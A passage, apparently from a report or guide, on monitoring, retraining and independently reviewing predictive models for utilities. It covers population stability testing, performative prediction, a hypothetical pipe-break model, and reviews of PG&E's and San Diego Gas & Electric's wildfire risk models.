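Staff should check inputs as well as scores, because changes in two inputs can cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) simulates a bank whose customers change in two respects while their average predicted risk stays about the same. But testing too many inputs produces frequent false alarms. If an analyst tests 30 unchanged inputs each year at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm in about four years out of five. Staff who get false alarms that often will stop investigating alarms.

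### The population stability index

Banks often use the population stability index to compare the customers they score today with the customers in a model's training data. The formula is

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the old share of category j and Pⱼ is its current share. Suppose the utility's mix of pipe materials has changed since it trained the model:

| Material | Share in training | Share now | Contribution to the index |
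|---|---|---|---|
| Cast iron | 50% | 35% | 0.053 |
| Ductile iron | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Plastic | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

By convention, a value below 0.10 means no substantial change, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 is reason to investigate, and a higher value may mean a new model is needed. The utility should therefore investigate.

These thresholds have a weak basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 example by Lewis, a writer on credit scoring. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, object that banks apply them without considering how often they produce false or missed alarms.

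Potgieter and colleagues simulated those errors. With 50 borrowers in ten equal groups and no real change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials. With 500 borrowers and a real shift of 0.1, it almost never reached 0.25. They count the second result as a failure too, but this seems harsh, because on the customary scale a shift of 0.1 calls for investigation rather than a new model.

If nothing has changed, the sample size times the index roughly follows a chi-square distribution, which is commonly used to test differences between counts. With three materials, 95% of its values fall below 6. The utility's value is 20,000 × 0.14, or about 2,800, so chance cannot explain the shift. But with 20,000 segments, even an index of 0.0003 would be statistically significant.

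It is more useful to ask why 3,000 segments changed from iron to plastic. At 400 renewals a year, the utility would need seven and a half years to replace that many. If the change happened in one year, the utility has probably taken over another network or someone has changed the codes in the register.

Even a real shift may do no harm. Suppose 1.6% of cast-iron segments, 0.5% of ductile-iron segments and 0.25% of plastic segments break each year. The new mix would lower the expected number of breaks from 200 to about 160, and the model's prediction for each pipe could still be right. But if a new pumping schedule doubled the breaks in every material, the index for materials would stay at zero. The index also becomes infinite if a new category appears, as du Pisanie and colleagues note, so the first pipe of a new material would set off the alarm.

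Potgieter and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each category. Here it is 35% + 30% + 20%, or 85%, which a board can understand without knowing logarithms. They also suggest that an organisation decide beforehand how large a change it can tolerate, for example five percentage points in any category.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, a 2026 article, also proposes setting the threshold to suit the organisation, based on the cost of changing the model and the cost of leaving it wrong, and then testing the threshold on known disruptions and quiet periods. The utility could run its alarm on its records since 2005 to see how often it would have sounded in years when nothing important happened.

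### When 235 segments break instead of 200

Suppose the model forecasts 200 breaks among the segments left in the ground, and crews record 235. If breaks were independent and 200 were the correct average, the yearly count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The count is therefore

(235 − 200) ÷ √200 = 35 ÷ 14.1 = 2.5

standard deviations above the forecast. A count this high would occur in about one year in a hundred, which seems to show that the model is failing.

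However, the calculation assumes that every winter is alike. Suppose differences between winters alone move the expected number of breaks up or down by about 30. The variance is then 200 + 30², or 1,100, and the standard deviation is 33. A count of 235 or more would occur in about one year in seven. A single freezing week that broke 40 shallow iron mains would more than explain the gap.

The analyst should look at when and where the extra breaks happened. If they happened during a frost, mostly on shallow iron mains, and neighbouring utilities had the same trouble, the weather is the likely cause. If they were spread through the year but confined to one district, a pressure fault or a change in the crews' reporting is more likely. Another 235 breaks after a mild winter would be much stronger evidence against the forecast, although the ranking might still be sound.

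### How renewals and inspections distort the evidence

Suppose the model is right, and the 400 listed segments would have 30 of next year's 200 breaks if the utility left them alone. The utility renews them all, and the new pipes have about two breaks. An analyst who ignores the renewals would get these results:

| | If nobody renewed the list | After renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks on the 400 listed segments | 30 | 2 |
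| Breaks in the whole network | 200 | 172 |
| Hit rate | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Capture rate | 15% | 1% |

The utility prevented the breaks the model predicted, so the model now looks worse than a random list, which would capture 2% of the breaks. A board that saw these figures might drop a good model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, describes a similar loss of trust in pandemic forecasts. If restrictions keep infections down, the public may conclude that the forecast was wrong.

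If a model is retrained on records that still describe a renewed segment as cast iron from 1958, it learns that old iron mains with many past breaks are safe. It then ranks similar mains low for replacement, and the utility leaves them in the ground until they break. After the next retraining, the model may rank them high again. Fybish and Susnjak warn of both underestimated risk and swings between model versions, though their main examples come from hospitals.

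Inspections can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 2% of mains have slow leaks, regardless of the model's risk score. Crews inspect all 1,000 high-scoring mains and find 20 leaks, but inspect only 100 of 1,000 low-scoring mains and find two. The log shows ten times as many leaks on the high-scoring mains, which seems to confirm the model.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues developed a theory of performative prediction for machine learning in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar worry in 1928, when he argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so undermine itself. He thought that natural events were different. Pipes cannot react to a forecast, but the forecast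 can still change the outcome if it leads a utility to dig them up before they fail.

Ordinary training assumes that the data stay the same whichever model an agency uses. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that arise when someone uses a model with settings θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a record z, then

performative risk(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

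The settings θ affect both the predictions and the records that test them. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model again. Under certain conditions, each round of retraining brings the model closer to a stable one, shrinking the remaining distance by at least a factor of

εβ ÷ γ

as long as this is below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the slope of the error function responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the error function curves. If the ratio is 0.5, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance. The proof does not cover collections of decision trees, because their error functions lack the required shape.

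A stable model can also be wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at those points do not contradict the model. For example, a model might rate mains in sandy soil as safe, so crews never inspect them or log their slow leaks. A model retrained on that log would again rate those mains as safe.

### Keeping some evidence independent of the model

If the utility records every treatment, the analyst can avoid the simplest error by counting breaks on new pipes separately and comparing the model's forecast with breaks on the 19,600 segments that the utility did not treat.

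Hospitals have the same difficulty when doctors treat the patients with the highest scores. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, a 2022 paper, shows that analysts can monitor some measures of performance from untreated patients alone. They can do this if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features have the same underlying risk, or if any bias in choosing patients for treatment stays constant. The method works best when treatment does not hide the cases where the model is getting worse. The utility renews every segment at the top of its list, so a fault in the model could stay hidden there.

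To check the top of the list, the utility could choose 40 of the 400 segments at random each year, delay their renewal by a year, and renew the next 40 on the list instead. The delayed segments would have about three breaks, and the 40 renewed in their place would otherwise have had about two, so the experiment would cause about one extra break a year, or $20,000 of harm. After five years, the utility would expect 15 breaks on the delayed segments if the model's probabilities were right, but only two if the list were no better than chance.

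Fybish and Susnjak point out that withholding treatment to collect data raises ethical problems in medicine. Delaying work on an ordinary street main is easier to defend, but the utility should exempt mains that serve hospitals.

Random inspections correct the other distortion. If crews chose the 100 low-scoring mains at random and recorded this, the analyst knows that each had a one-in-ten chance of inspection. Counting each of their two leaks ten times gives an estimate of 20 leaks, the same as for the high-scoring mains. If crews had inspected no low-scoring mains, no weighting could recover the number of leaks. The utility should therefore inspect a random sample of the whole network every year, including pipes that the model rates as safe. According to the 2023 study *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, monitoring a model becomes a question of cause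 and effect once the model affects outcomes, and analysts must decide whether observation is enough or they need to intervene.

### Retraining, recalibration and withdrawal

An agency that finds a fault has several possible responses:

| Response | What it can repair | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a schedule | Gradual changes in pipes or conditions | The model learns from a temporary shock or from the effects of its own use |
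| Retrain on an alarm | Large changes between scheduled dates | False alarms use up staff time, and real ones may come late |
| Recalibrate | Wrong probabilities, if the ranking is still good | The correction follows one year's weather |
| Withdraw the model | Continued spending on a list that no longer beats the baseline | The agency drops a good model after one bad year |

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies for updating a model that predicts loan defaults. They trained it on pre-2010 loans and followed it through nine yearly groups of loans, from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a burden of five units to retraining and one to recalibration. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates, and yearly swing is the sum of the average year-to-year changes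 in the area under the curve (AUC) and in calibration error.

| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Yearly swing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Respond to alarms | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The alarm policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. It kept more than half of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that it also had the smallest swing, but the uncertainty range for that figure overlaps those of the other policies. They chose the alarm thresholds using the same nine years for which they report results, and assumed that each year's defaults were fully known before the next update.

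A small swing is also a doubtful goal, since a model that is equally wrong every year has no swing. One alarm policy that recalibrated only once had a larger swing but a lower calibration error, 0.026, and most utilities would prefer it.

If the utility recalibrates yearly, the winter with 235 breaks will lead it to forecast 235 for the next ordinary year, which is 35 too many. It should recalibrate on several years of outcomes instead.

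Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, reached a different conclusion about alarms. The study covers 3,933 simulation runs in which a model could retrain only a limited number of times. In the main artificial dataset, the link between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, accuracy after the change was:

| Type of change | Fixed schedule | Alarm on high error | Statistical change detector |
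|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% |

The error alarm used 66% to 77% of its retrainings on random variation, before the change happened. The statistical detector often missed gradual change. Alarms did somewhat better when conditions went back and forth, but this could be chance.

Dasari assumed that the true outcome arrives immediately after each prediction, and expects delays to make alarms perform worse. But *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (November 2026) describes tests with delayed outcomes in which a cautious, learned policy beat several common rules, including a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. Whether an alarm beats a schedule may therefore depend on how well the alarm is designed.

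None of these comparisons tested a model that plans infrastructure spending. Dasari tried data from a wind farm and from pump sensors but rejected both. The wind-farm records provided too few separate before-and-after comparisons, and the pump model was always over 99.9% accurate.

A utility that draws up one list a year faces a less stark choice, because it can retrain every year as a trial, compare the new version with the current one, and use alarms to trigger an investigation rather than automatic retraining. The computing costs very little compared with $36 million of renewals. Staff time for checking the new version probably costs more than the computing.

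Withdrawing the model requires a working alternative, so the utility should produce its oldest-first and past-breaks lists every year even while it uses the model. It should also decide in advance what would trigger withdrawal. For example, it might withdraw the model if the model's lead over the better of the two lists, measured on segments that the utility left alone and averaged over three years, falls below ten breaks a year. Serious data errors would justify withdrawal at once.

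*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* describes a similar sequence for mobile networks. A program first recalibrates a failing model, then retrains part of it, then replaces it, and finally falls back on fixed rules, logging every step. The 2026 design has run only in an emulated network, and the paper leaves the alarm thresholds to later work.

### Electricity forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

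France ordered people to stay at home from 17 March 2020. Electricity use fell, and the daily pattern on weekdays came to resemble a Saturday's. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured the effect on forecasts. All three worked for EDF, the country's main electricity provider. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand:

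| Forecasting method | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Model that adapts to new data | not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model adjusted with Italian data | not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |

The adaptive model recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had set it to adapt slowly until the lockdown began and much faster from that date. All the methods also used actual temperatures, whereas a real forecast has to use predicted ones.

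Italy had locked down a week before France, so its data helped most at the start. On the first two days, the typical forecast error was 1,984 megawatts with the Italian adjustment and 3,005 without it. Later the adjustment made the forecasts worse, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

Another remedy was to measure the cause directly, by adding data on people's movements. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, a 2021 paper, reports that this reduced forecast errors by about two to four percentage points.

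Year-long forecasts, which are closer to planning, had the opposite problem. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* describes forecasts for France and Germany that treated the drop in load in spring 2020 as lasting, and so stayed too low for much of the following year. In the 2024 study, adding an input that marked lockdown days kept the forecast near its earlier level, but this version used lockdown dates that nobody could have known in advance.

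An electricity company gets a new result every half-hour, so its model can correct itself within days, while the hypothetical utility would have to wait a year. A road agency that retrained a traffic model on counts from 2020 could plan for empty roads that soon filled up again. It should keep the unusual records but mark them, and compare versions trained with and without them before it changes any spending.

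### When a retrained model needs a new test

The utility's final test kept the model's code and settings fixed but retrained it with each added year of data, so it tested the retraining procedure as well as the model's first version. If the utility keeps to that procedure, each new version needs only a routine check of its data, its probabilities and its list. The analyst can run the old and new versions on the same December data and compare their lists. An overlap of 360 of the 400 segments needs little explanation, but if the lists share only 200, the analyst should find out why before anyone uses the new one.

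The utility needs a fresh validation if it:

- adds an input, changes the type of model or alters its settings;
- changes the definition of a break or the period that the model predicts;
- uses the scores for a different treatment, such as relining;
- extends the model to a new area; or
- retrains on data from a major shock, or on data with missing records of treatment.

Recalibration usually needs less testing. If it multiplies every segment's odds by the same factor, the ranking stays the same and the analyst needs to check only the probabilities. Using one factor for iron pipes and another for plastic can change the ranking, so the analyst then needs to test that too.

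If developers change the inputs after studying the breaks of 2026 and 2027, they need to use later breaks for the new version's final test. The utility could run the new version in shadow during 2028 while using the old version or a baseline rule to choose renewals. If the old version has a serious fault, the utility should use the baseline rule.

Validation also has to finish before the next version is due. In one of Dasari's simulations, updates were scheduled every 500 steps but each took 520, so the model missed every other update. A utility that retrains every year but takes 13 months to approve each version would have the same problem.

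## Independent review and the evidence file

The hypothetical utility's staff chose the vendor, designed the sealed test and now run the model, so they have reasons to want it to succeed. Someone who had no part in that work should try to show that the model is wrong before $36 million a year depends on it.

### What a reviewer does

The reviewer needs the code, the data as they stood each December, the settings filed before the final test, a log of every version the developers tried, and the renewal lists with the engineers' changes. A reviewer who has only the vendor's report can check the reasoning but not the results.

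The easiest check is to rerun the test. Suppose the filed code, run on the data from December 2020, produces a list of 400 segments, and only 310 of them are on the list the vendor submitted for 2021. Unless chance plays a large part in training, the vendor must have used different code or data, or changed the list by hand. In that case, the utility can learn little from the test result about the program it is about to use.

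The reviewer also questions the data and the target. To check the data, the reviewer traces 100 randomly chosen breaks back to crews' notes and invoices and counts how many are logged against the wrong pipe. Engineers and residents may object to the target, for instance because they care more about long interruptions than about the number of breaks.

Comparing the vendor's model with a simpler one shows whether the added complexity is worth paying for. The reviewer could tune a simple logistic regression on data from 2016 to 2020 and score it on the final test years. If it catches 29 breaks a year and the vendor's model catches 31, the utility could use the simpler model and save most of the fee.

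The reviewer looks for the model's limits by giving it difficult inputs, such as a main with no installation date or one older than any in the records. The reviewer also checks how much small changes to an input affect the ranking. If changing a main's installation date from 1958 to 1960 drops it from 150th place to 900th, the ranking depends heavily on dates that a clerk may have guessed.

Finally, the reviewer checks how engineers used the scores. If engineers swap out 150 of the 400 segments, the test evaluated a different list from the one they used. The reviewer can ask for the reasons behind a sample of swaps and count later breaks on the segments they removed.

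*The Machine Learning Validation Challenge*, an article from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, gives a similar set of principles, credited to the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy. The principles are to review the data for bias and gaps, test on separate data, try to break the algorithm with the riskiest inputs, fit it into the organisation's systems, retrain it periodically, and use independent review to overcome the industry's blind spots. The list is sensible but omits tracing what people do with the output. Its advice on retraining also needs care, because a model can learn from the effects of its own use.

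### An evidence file

An evidence file states what the agency claims about a model, the smaller claims on which this depends, the evidence for each, and the doubts that remain. Safety engineers call a structured argument of this kind an assurance case. The invented utility's file might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Unresolved doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model is good enough to choose next year's 400 renewals. | Claims 2 to 6 | The test years included no severe winter. |
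| 2. Reported breaks are a fair measure of harm. | Repair and damage costs for 200 past breaks | Slow leaks never reach the log. |
| 3. The break log is accurate enough. | The reviewer traced 100 breaks, and 94 were on the right segment. | Western crews may log fewer of their breaks. |
| 4. No later information reached the model. | The vendor submitted each list before receiving that year's breaks. | The vendor worked for the utility in 2022 and may have kept records. |
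| 5. The model beats the better baseline by at least ten breaks a year. | Out of 1,000 breaks in five years, the model caught 155 and the past-breaks rule caught 95, a lead of 12 a year. | The 95% interval for the lead is about 7 to 17. |
| 6. Engineers largely follow the list. | In a pilot year, 340 of 400 renewals came from it. | Nobody knows whether the other 60 were better choices. |

The interval in claim 5 assumes that both methods caught the same 55 breaks, the model alone caught 100 and the rule alone caught 40. The model's lead over the rule passes the utility's written test, which uses the average, but the true lead could be below ten.

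Linking the claims shows which others are affected when one is wrong. Claim 5 depends on claim 4, so if the vendor already had the 2022 breaks, the figure of 155 is too high even though the utility counted correctly. The utility could recalculate the lead without 2022. A conclusion that depends on several claims can also be doubtful even when each claim is probably true. If claims 2 to 6 each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true.

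Each doubt needs an owner, a date and a next step, but it does not have to block approval. For example, the utility could approve the model for one year while it checks the western log against emergency calls, and let engineers choose the western renewals in the meantime.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, sets out six stages for building a file like this. Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021 for machines such as self-driving vehicles. Developers define the system and its hazards, turn these into requirements for the model, and then assemble evidence on the data, training, testing and the model's behaviour once installed. Each stage sets conditions for the next. For example, if a utility requires its model to protect hospitals, developers must include enough hospital mains in the data and report test results for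 those mains separately.

The method suits hazards that engineers can define, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. A poor renewal list causes harm mostly through missed opportunities, and there is no clear threshold between safe and unsafe. The utility has to set that threshold itself, and can use its margin over the baseline to do so.

### E3's review of Pacific Gas and Electric's model

Real reviews are often narrower. In 2021 PG&E hired Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), a consultancy, to review the model that helps it decide where to reduce wildfire risk on its local power lines. *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2021) is based on PG&E's documents, data PG&E supplied on request and three months of weekly discussions with its modellers.

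The model gave a risk score to each 100-metre square along the lines. PG&E predicted ignitions involving wires separately from those caused by vegetation. It used only fire-season ignitions in districts with a high fire threat, which left 240 for the wire model and 220 for the vegetation model.

With so few examples, PG&E chose maximum entropy, a method ecologists use to map a species from the places where people have seen it. The method finds the most even spread of risk that matches the average conditions at known ignitions. If the records contain no strong evidence that humidity matters, for example, the method assumes humidity has no effect. Each model had fewer than 100 adjustable settings, so it could memorise less of the data than a large collection of decision trees could.

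PG&E supplied the main evidence of the models' predictive power. On 2019 ignitions, which the developers had held out for testing, its previous model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.5, no better than guessing, while the new models had 0.74 for wires and 0.64 for vegetation. E3 did not rerun the test, and its review gives no margin of error. If a fifth of the 220 vegetation ignitions happened in 2019, the 0.64 could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

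A model that does no better than chance is also a weak baseline. The company's own experts would have been a stronger one, and Orans and colleagues found that the new model had so far revealed little that those experts did not already know. They were encouraged that most of the equipment with the highest predicted risk lay in districts already mapped as high-threat. But PG&E had trained the models only on ignitions in those districts, so some agreement between the predictions and the map was likely.

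At E3's request, PG&E also tested its decision to train on ignitions instead of the far more numerous power cuts. The AUC for vegetation ignitions was 0.684 when the model was trained on ignitions and 0.658 when it was trained on power cuts. With 220 ignitions, each score could be off by about 0.04, so the difference is too small to show which training data works better.

Orans and colleagues concluded that the model suited its "relatively narrow purpose" of showing where to focus work on the local network. The evidence supports a cautious version of that conclusion, but the review had three large gaps.

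E3 did not validate the fire simulations, because it considered this a job for forest-fire experts. Yet the harm scores from these simulations had the largest influence on the final ranking. PG&E simulated 452 fires at each location, on days with the worst fire weather. It gave a catastrophic fire about 13,000 points, a destructive one about 7,000 and anything smaller almost none, then averaged the points across all 452 fires. A location with 20 destructive fires and no catastrophic ones would score about 310. If slightly different cutoffs made ten more fires count as destructive, the score would rise to about 465. Orans and colleagues recommended gradual scores instead of sharp categories, and a range of uncertainty for each location. California's Wildfire Safety Advisory Board later found that the historical data behind planning models leave out some realistic extremes.

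The model also could not compare ways of reducing the risk. It might show that a line was dangerous, but not whether the company should bury it, insulate it or cut back the trees.

The last gap concerned the model's effect on decisions. E3 asked for a list of how the new model had changed where PG&E chose to work, but PG&E could not provide one because it kept no formal before-and-after record. The review is therefore fair evidence that the new model ranked places better than the old one did, but almost no evidence that PG&E chose better projects as a result.

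### What version 4 changed

PG&E's *Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Version 4 (WDRM v4) Documentation* (2024) traces the model through four versions. E3's 2021 review covered the second.

| Version | Used for | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work in 2019 to 2021 | Risk for whole circuits and sections of circuits |
| 2 | Plans from 2021 | Ignitions from wires and vegetation, in 100-metre squares |
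| 3 | The 2023 wildfire plan | 17 causes, including animals, vehicles and transformers |
| 4 | The 2026 wildfire plan | 23 causes, many of them for individual pieces of equipment |

Version 4, which an internal committee approved in January 2024, simulates fires for 24 hours instead of eight. It also adjusts the harm for how easily people could escape and crews could fight the fire. The changes spread the risk over a wider area. The amount of line that accounts for 80% of the risk in high-threat districts rose from 10,000 miles in version 3 to 14,400 miles in version 4 (14,600 in the document's summary), so the company would have to treat at least 44% more line to deal with the same share. Relative risk fell in the western Sierra Nevada and rose in the coastal mountains.

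PG&E says that plans made with one version of its model do not become outdated or incorrect when the next version appears. That is hard to accept without knowing how many of version 3's top-ranked sections still rank near the top. Once a line is buried, the company cannot move it to the coast, and the shift in rankings is large enough that a reviewer should ask for that number before the next round of digging.

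PG&E's *RaDA Modeling Algorithms and Methodologies Version 1 Documentation* (2024) defines a "concentration factor", which is the lift for the top 20% of locations and cannot exceed 5. PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024) gives the results, of which these are a selection:

| Cause | Ignitions per fire season | AUC for failures | AUC for ignitions | Lift for ignitions, top 20% |
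|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical faults on poles | 103 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| Fallen wires | 70 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| Failed transformers | 20.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Capacitor banks | 13 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| Leaking transformers | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 5.0 |

The model for fallen wires predicts failures fairly well but is much worse at predicting ignitions, which a wildfire programme needs to prevent. The 20% of locations it ranks highest have only about 36% of the ignitions. The lift for leaking transformers is the highest possible, but the event records contain only one ignition from that cause. A reviewer should require the number of events beside every score.

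Capacitor banks, which help keep the voltage steady, are more worrying. Nearly three in ten of their failures start a fire, the highest rate of any equipment in the study, and the model can barely predict which banks will fail. PG&E suggests that the model does poorly because crews inspect the banks every year and deal with the obvious problems first. If so, the poor score partly reflects good maintenance, and an annual inspection may be a better safeguard than the model's ranking.

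How PG&E split its data deserves more attention than any single score. Where the documentation gives yearly counts, the training and test events come from the same years. To estimate which failures lead to fires, the company trained on a random three-quarters of the events and tested on the rest. Neither test measures how well the model predicts a future fire season, and both are easier than the 2019 test of version 2.

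PG&E also reports that version 4 generally performs better than version 3, but some scores fell, including the AUC for voltage regulators, which dropped from 0.88 to 0.62. The company had redesigned that model to predict failures of individual devices instead of failures in a map square, so the two figures measure performance on different tasks. To find out whether version 4 is better, a reviewer would run both versions on the same later year and count the ignitions in the miles each ranked highest.

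E3's criticisms had some effect. PG&E tried several algorithms for its equipment models and replaced maximum entropy with boosted decision trees for most of them. E3 also reviewed version 4. In the passages that PG&E quotes, E3 praises considerable improvement but also asks the company to include uncertainty in the model's outputs, a step E3 had already called essential in 2021.

### PA Consulting's review of San Diego's model

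San Diego Gas & Electric's planning model recommends whether to bury a section of power line or cover its wires with insulation. It uses fixed formulas, not machine learning. PA Consulting's *WiNGS-Planning Assurance Report* (2023), which the utility commissioned partly to meet state filing requirements, calls the model robust and identifies no high-severity problems.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because PA Consulting set out to review only the approach and methods, not to verify the assumptions or calculations. It defines a high-severity problem as one likely to change the recommended work on a section of line. A reviewer who has not checked the calculations can't rule out such a problem.

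The detailed findings are more useful than the verdict:

- The company had no documented process for validating the model's results, and it ran only one check on incoming data.
- It had not updated its index of equipment condition since 2020. The index already included the age of the wires, and a later step may have counted age again.
- The estimate of trees that could hit a line treated the wires as if they lay on the ground, so it included trees too short to reach them.
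- One section showed 255 possible tree strikes along 0.05 miles of overhead line, which may mean that the count included trees beside buried parts of the same section.
- Most of the people involved in the original model had left, and nobody could explain some of its assumptions.

The developers also did not test individual parts of the code. PA Consulting rates this as medium severity in its summary but low in its detailed recommendations, so a board's impression of the severity would depend on which part it read.

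San Diego had a better process than PG&E for tracing decisions. Engineers who departed from the model's recommendation had to explain why and get approval from executives. PA Consulting says the engineers accepted most recommendations, but the company did not measure the percentage, and PA Consulting suggested that it do so. The company could also record the reasons for departures by type, because changes due to steep ground would call for a different remedy from changes due to bad data.

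Neither reviewer reran the model it reviewed. E3 focused more on predictive power, and PA Consulting more on data handling, code and record-keeping. A full review needs to cover all these areas and include specialists in how fires spread.

### Lessons from a rail franchise and from banks

The British government's approach to checking models grew out of a failed rail contract. In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the West Coast main line. Virgin, the existing operator, went to court, and in October the department cancelled the competition. Officials had used a model designed for another purpose to work out how large a loan each bidder should have available in case the business struggled. The model's results left out inflation, but officials treated them as if they included it. At 2.5% inflation, £100 million in today's money becomes about £138 million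 after 13 years, so a mistake of this kind can make the loan much too small.

Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed the models used across government. His 2013 report recommended that each business-critical model have a named senior owner and be checked in proportion to the risk. The Treasury turned these ideas into guidance in the Aqua Book, first published in 2015. It gives separate roles to the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and the assurer who checks it. It also distinguishes verification (checking that a model calculates correctly) from validation (checking that it suits the decision). A model borrowed from another task can calculate correctly and still be unsuitable for the decision.

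Banking supervisors have reached similar conclusions. SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, warns that a bank can lose money because a model is wrong or because staff misuse a sound one. It calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the knowledge to find faults, no stake in hiding them and enough influence to get them fixed. These reviewers examine the model's design, compare its predictions with outcomes and keep monitoring it. A bank has to do this for models it buys as well as those it builds. The Bank of England's principles for banks, in force since May 2024, add that a bank should list all its models and rank them by risk, so that the riskiest get the most scrutiny. Supervisors revise such guidance, so an agency should check for the latest edition before writing it into a contract.

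Much of this applies directly to infrastructure. A utility can list its models, name an owner for each, hold vendors to the same standard as its own staff, and record which uses it has approved. The distinction between error and misuse is especially helpful. For example, the second version of PG&E's model might have been adequate for ranking places but still the wrong tool for choosing between burying a line and trimming trees.

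Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder to transfer from banks to utilities. A large bank may have thousands of loan defaults in a year, while the invented utility has 200 breaks and prevents many of the breaks its model predicts. Its reviewers therefore have to rely more on sealed tests, random inspections and engineering knowledge. Residents bear much of the loss when a pipe or wildfire model fails, whereas much of the loss from a bad lending model falls on the bank's shareholders. This is a reason to publish reviews that a bank would keep private.

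### Who pays the reviewer, and what the reviewer may see

PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric each chose and paid their own reviewer. A consultancy that hopes to be hired again has a reason to soften its criticism. E3's lead reviewer had worked for PG&E in the 1980s, and his team had since worked extensively on PG&E's network. That experience helps a reviewer ask good questions, but it can also make the company's assumptions seem normal.

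Openness can offset some of this. Orans and colleagues state that PG&E did not review or edit their report, and they include the slides of draft findings they showed the company, so readers can see what changed. They also published findings that were awkward for PG&E, such as the lack of a record of how the model had affected its work. An agency could go further by letting its regulator choose the reviewer, fixing the fee in advance and changing firms every few years. A small utility that can't afford a consultancy could exchange analysts with a neighbouring utility for two weeks.

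Official bodies can be more independent, but they need data too. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board said limited data was a key obstacle to judging independently whether the electricity companies' wildfire work was effective. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also has an independent monitor for PG&E. The CPUC's *ISM Status Update Report 6* (2025) covers changes to the company's wildfire models, among other subjects.

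Commercial secrecy can make a review ineffective, regardless of who pays for it. Orans and colleagues describe a model that Florida's regulator accepted as a basis for Tampa Electric's spending on stronger power lines. It was the only model they knew of that tried to estimate how much such work reduces risk, but its methods were opaque and belonged to Emera, Tampa Electric's parent company. Outsiders could see the estimated benefits but could not check how the company had calculated them.

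A sealed test lets the utility score a vendor's list of pipes without seeing the code. But it cannot show why the model chose a pipe, what it would do with unusual inputs or whether the vendor had access to later records. The utility should therefore agree on the reviewer's access before it signs a contract. The vendor could let the reviewer run the code on the vendor's computers under a confidentiality agreement, and then publish the test results, the list of inputs and the known faults. If the vendor refuses, the utility should record the refusal in the evidence file as an unresolved doubt and consider whether a simpler, open model would do nearly as well.

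### How much review is enough

A rough calculation can show how much a review is worth. Suppose the invented utility's model has a one-in-ten chance of having a hidden fault that would eliminate its lead of 12 breaks a year, and that monitoring would take three years to expose it. At $20,000 of harm per break, the fault would cost $720,000. A review certain to find it would be worth up to $72,000, enough to pay an outside analyst to rerun the tests and build a rival model.

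A model that only decides where to send an inspector needs much less review, perhaps a day's work by a colleague who did not build it. A wildfire model needs far more. If it had the same one-in-ten chance of a fault, and the fault raised the chance of a $5 billion fire by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $5 million before counting any deaths. That would justify hiring fire scientists to test the simulations and running a second fire-spread model, work that E3's review left out.

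## What laws and official rules require

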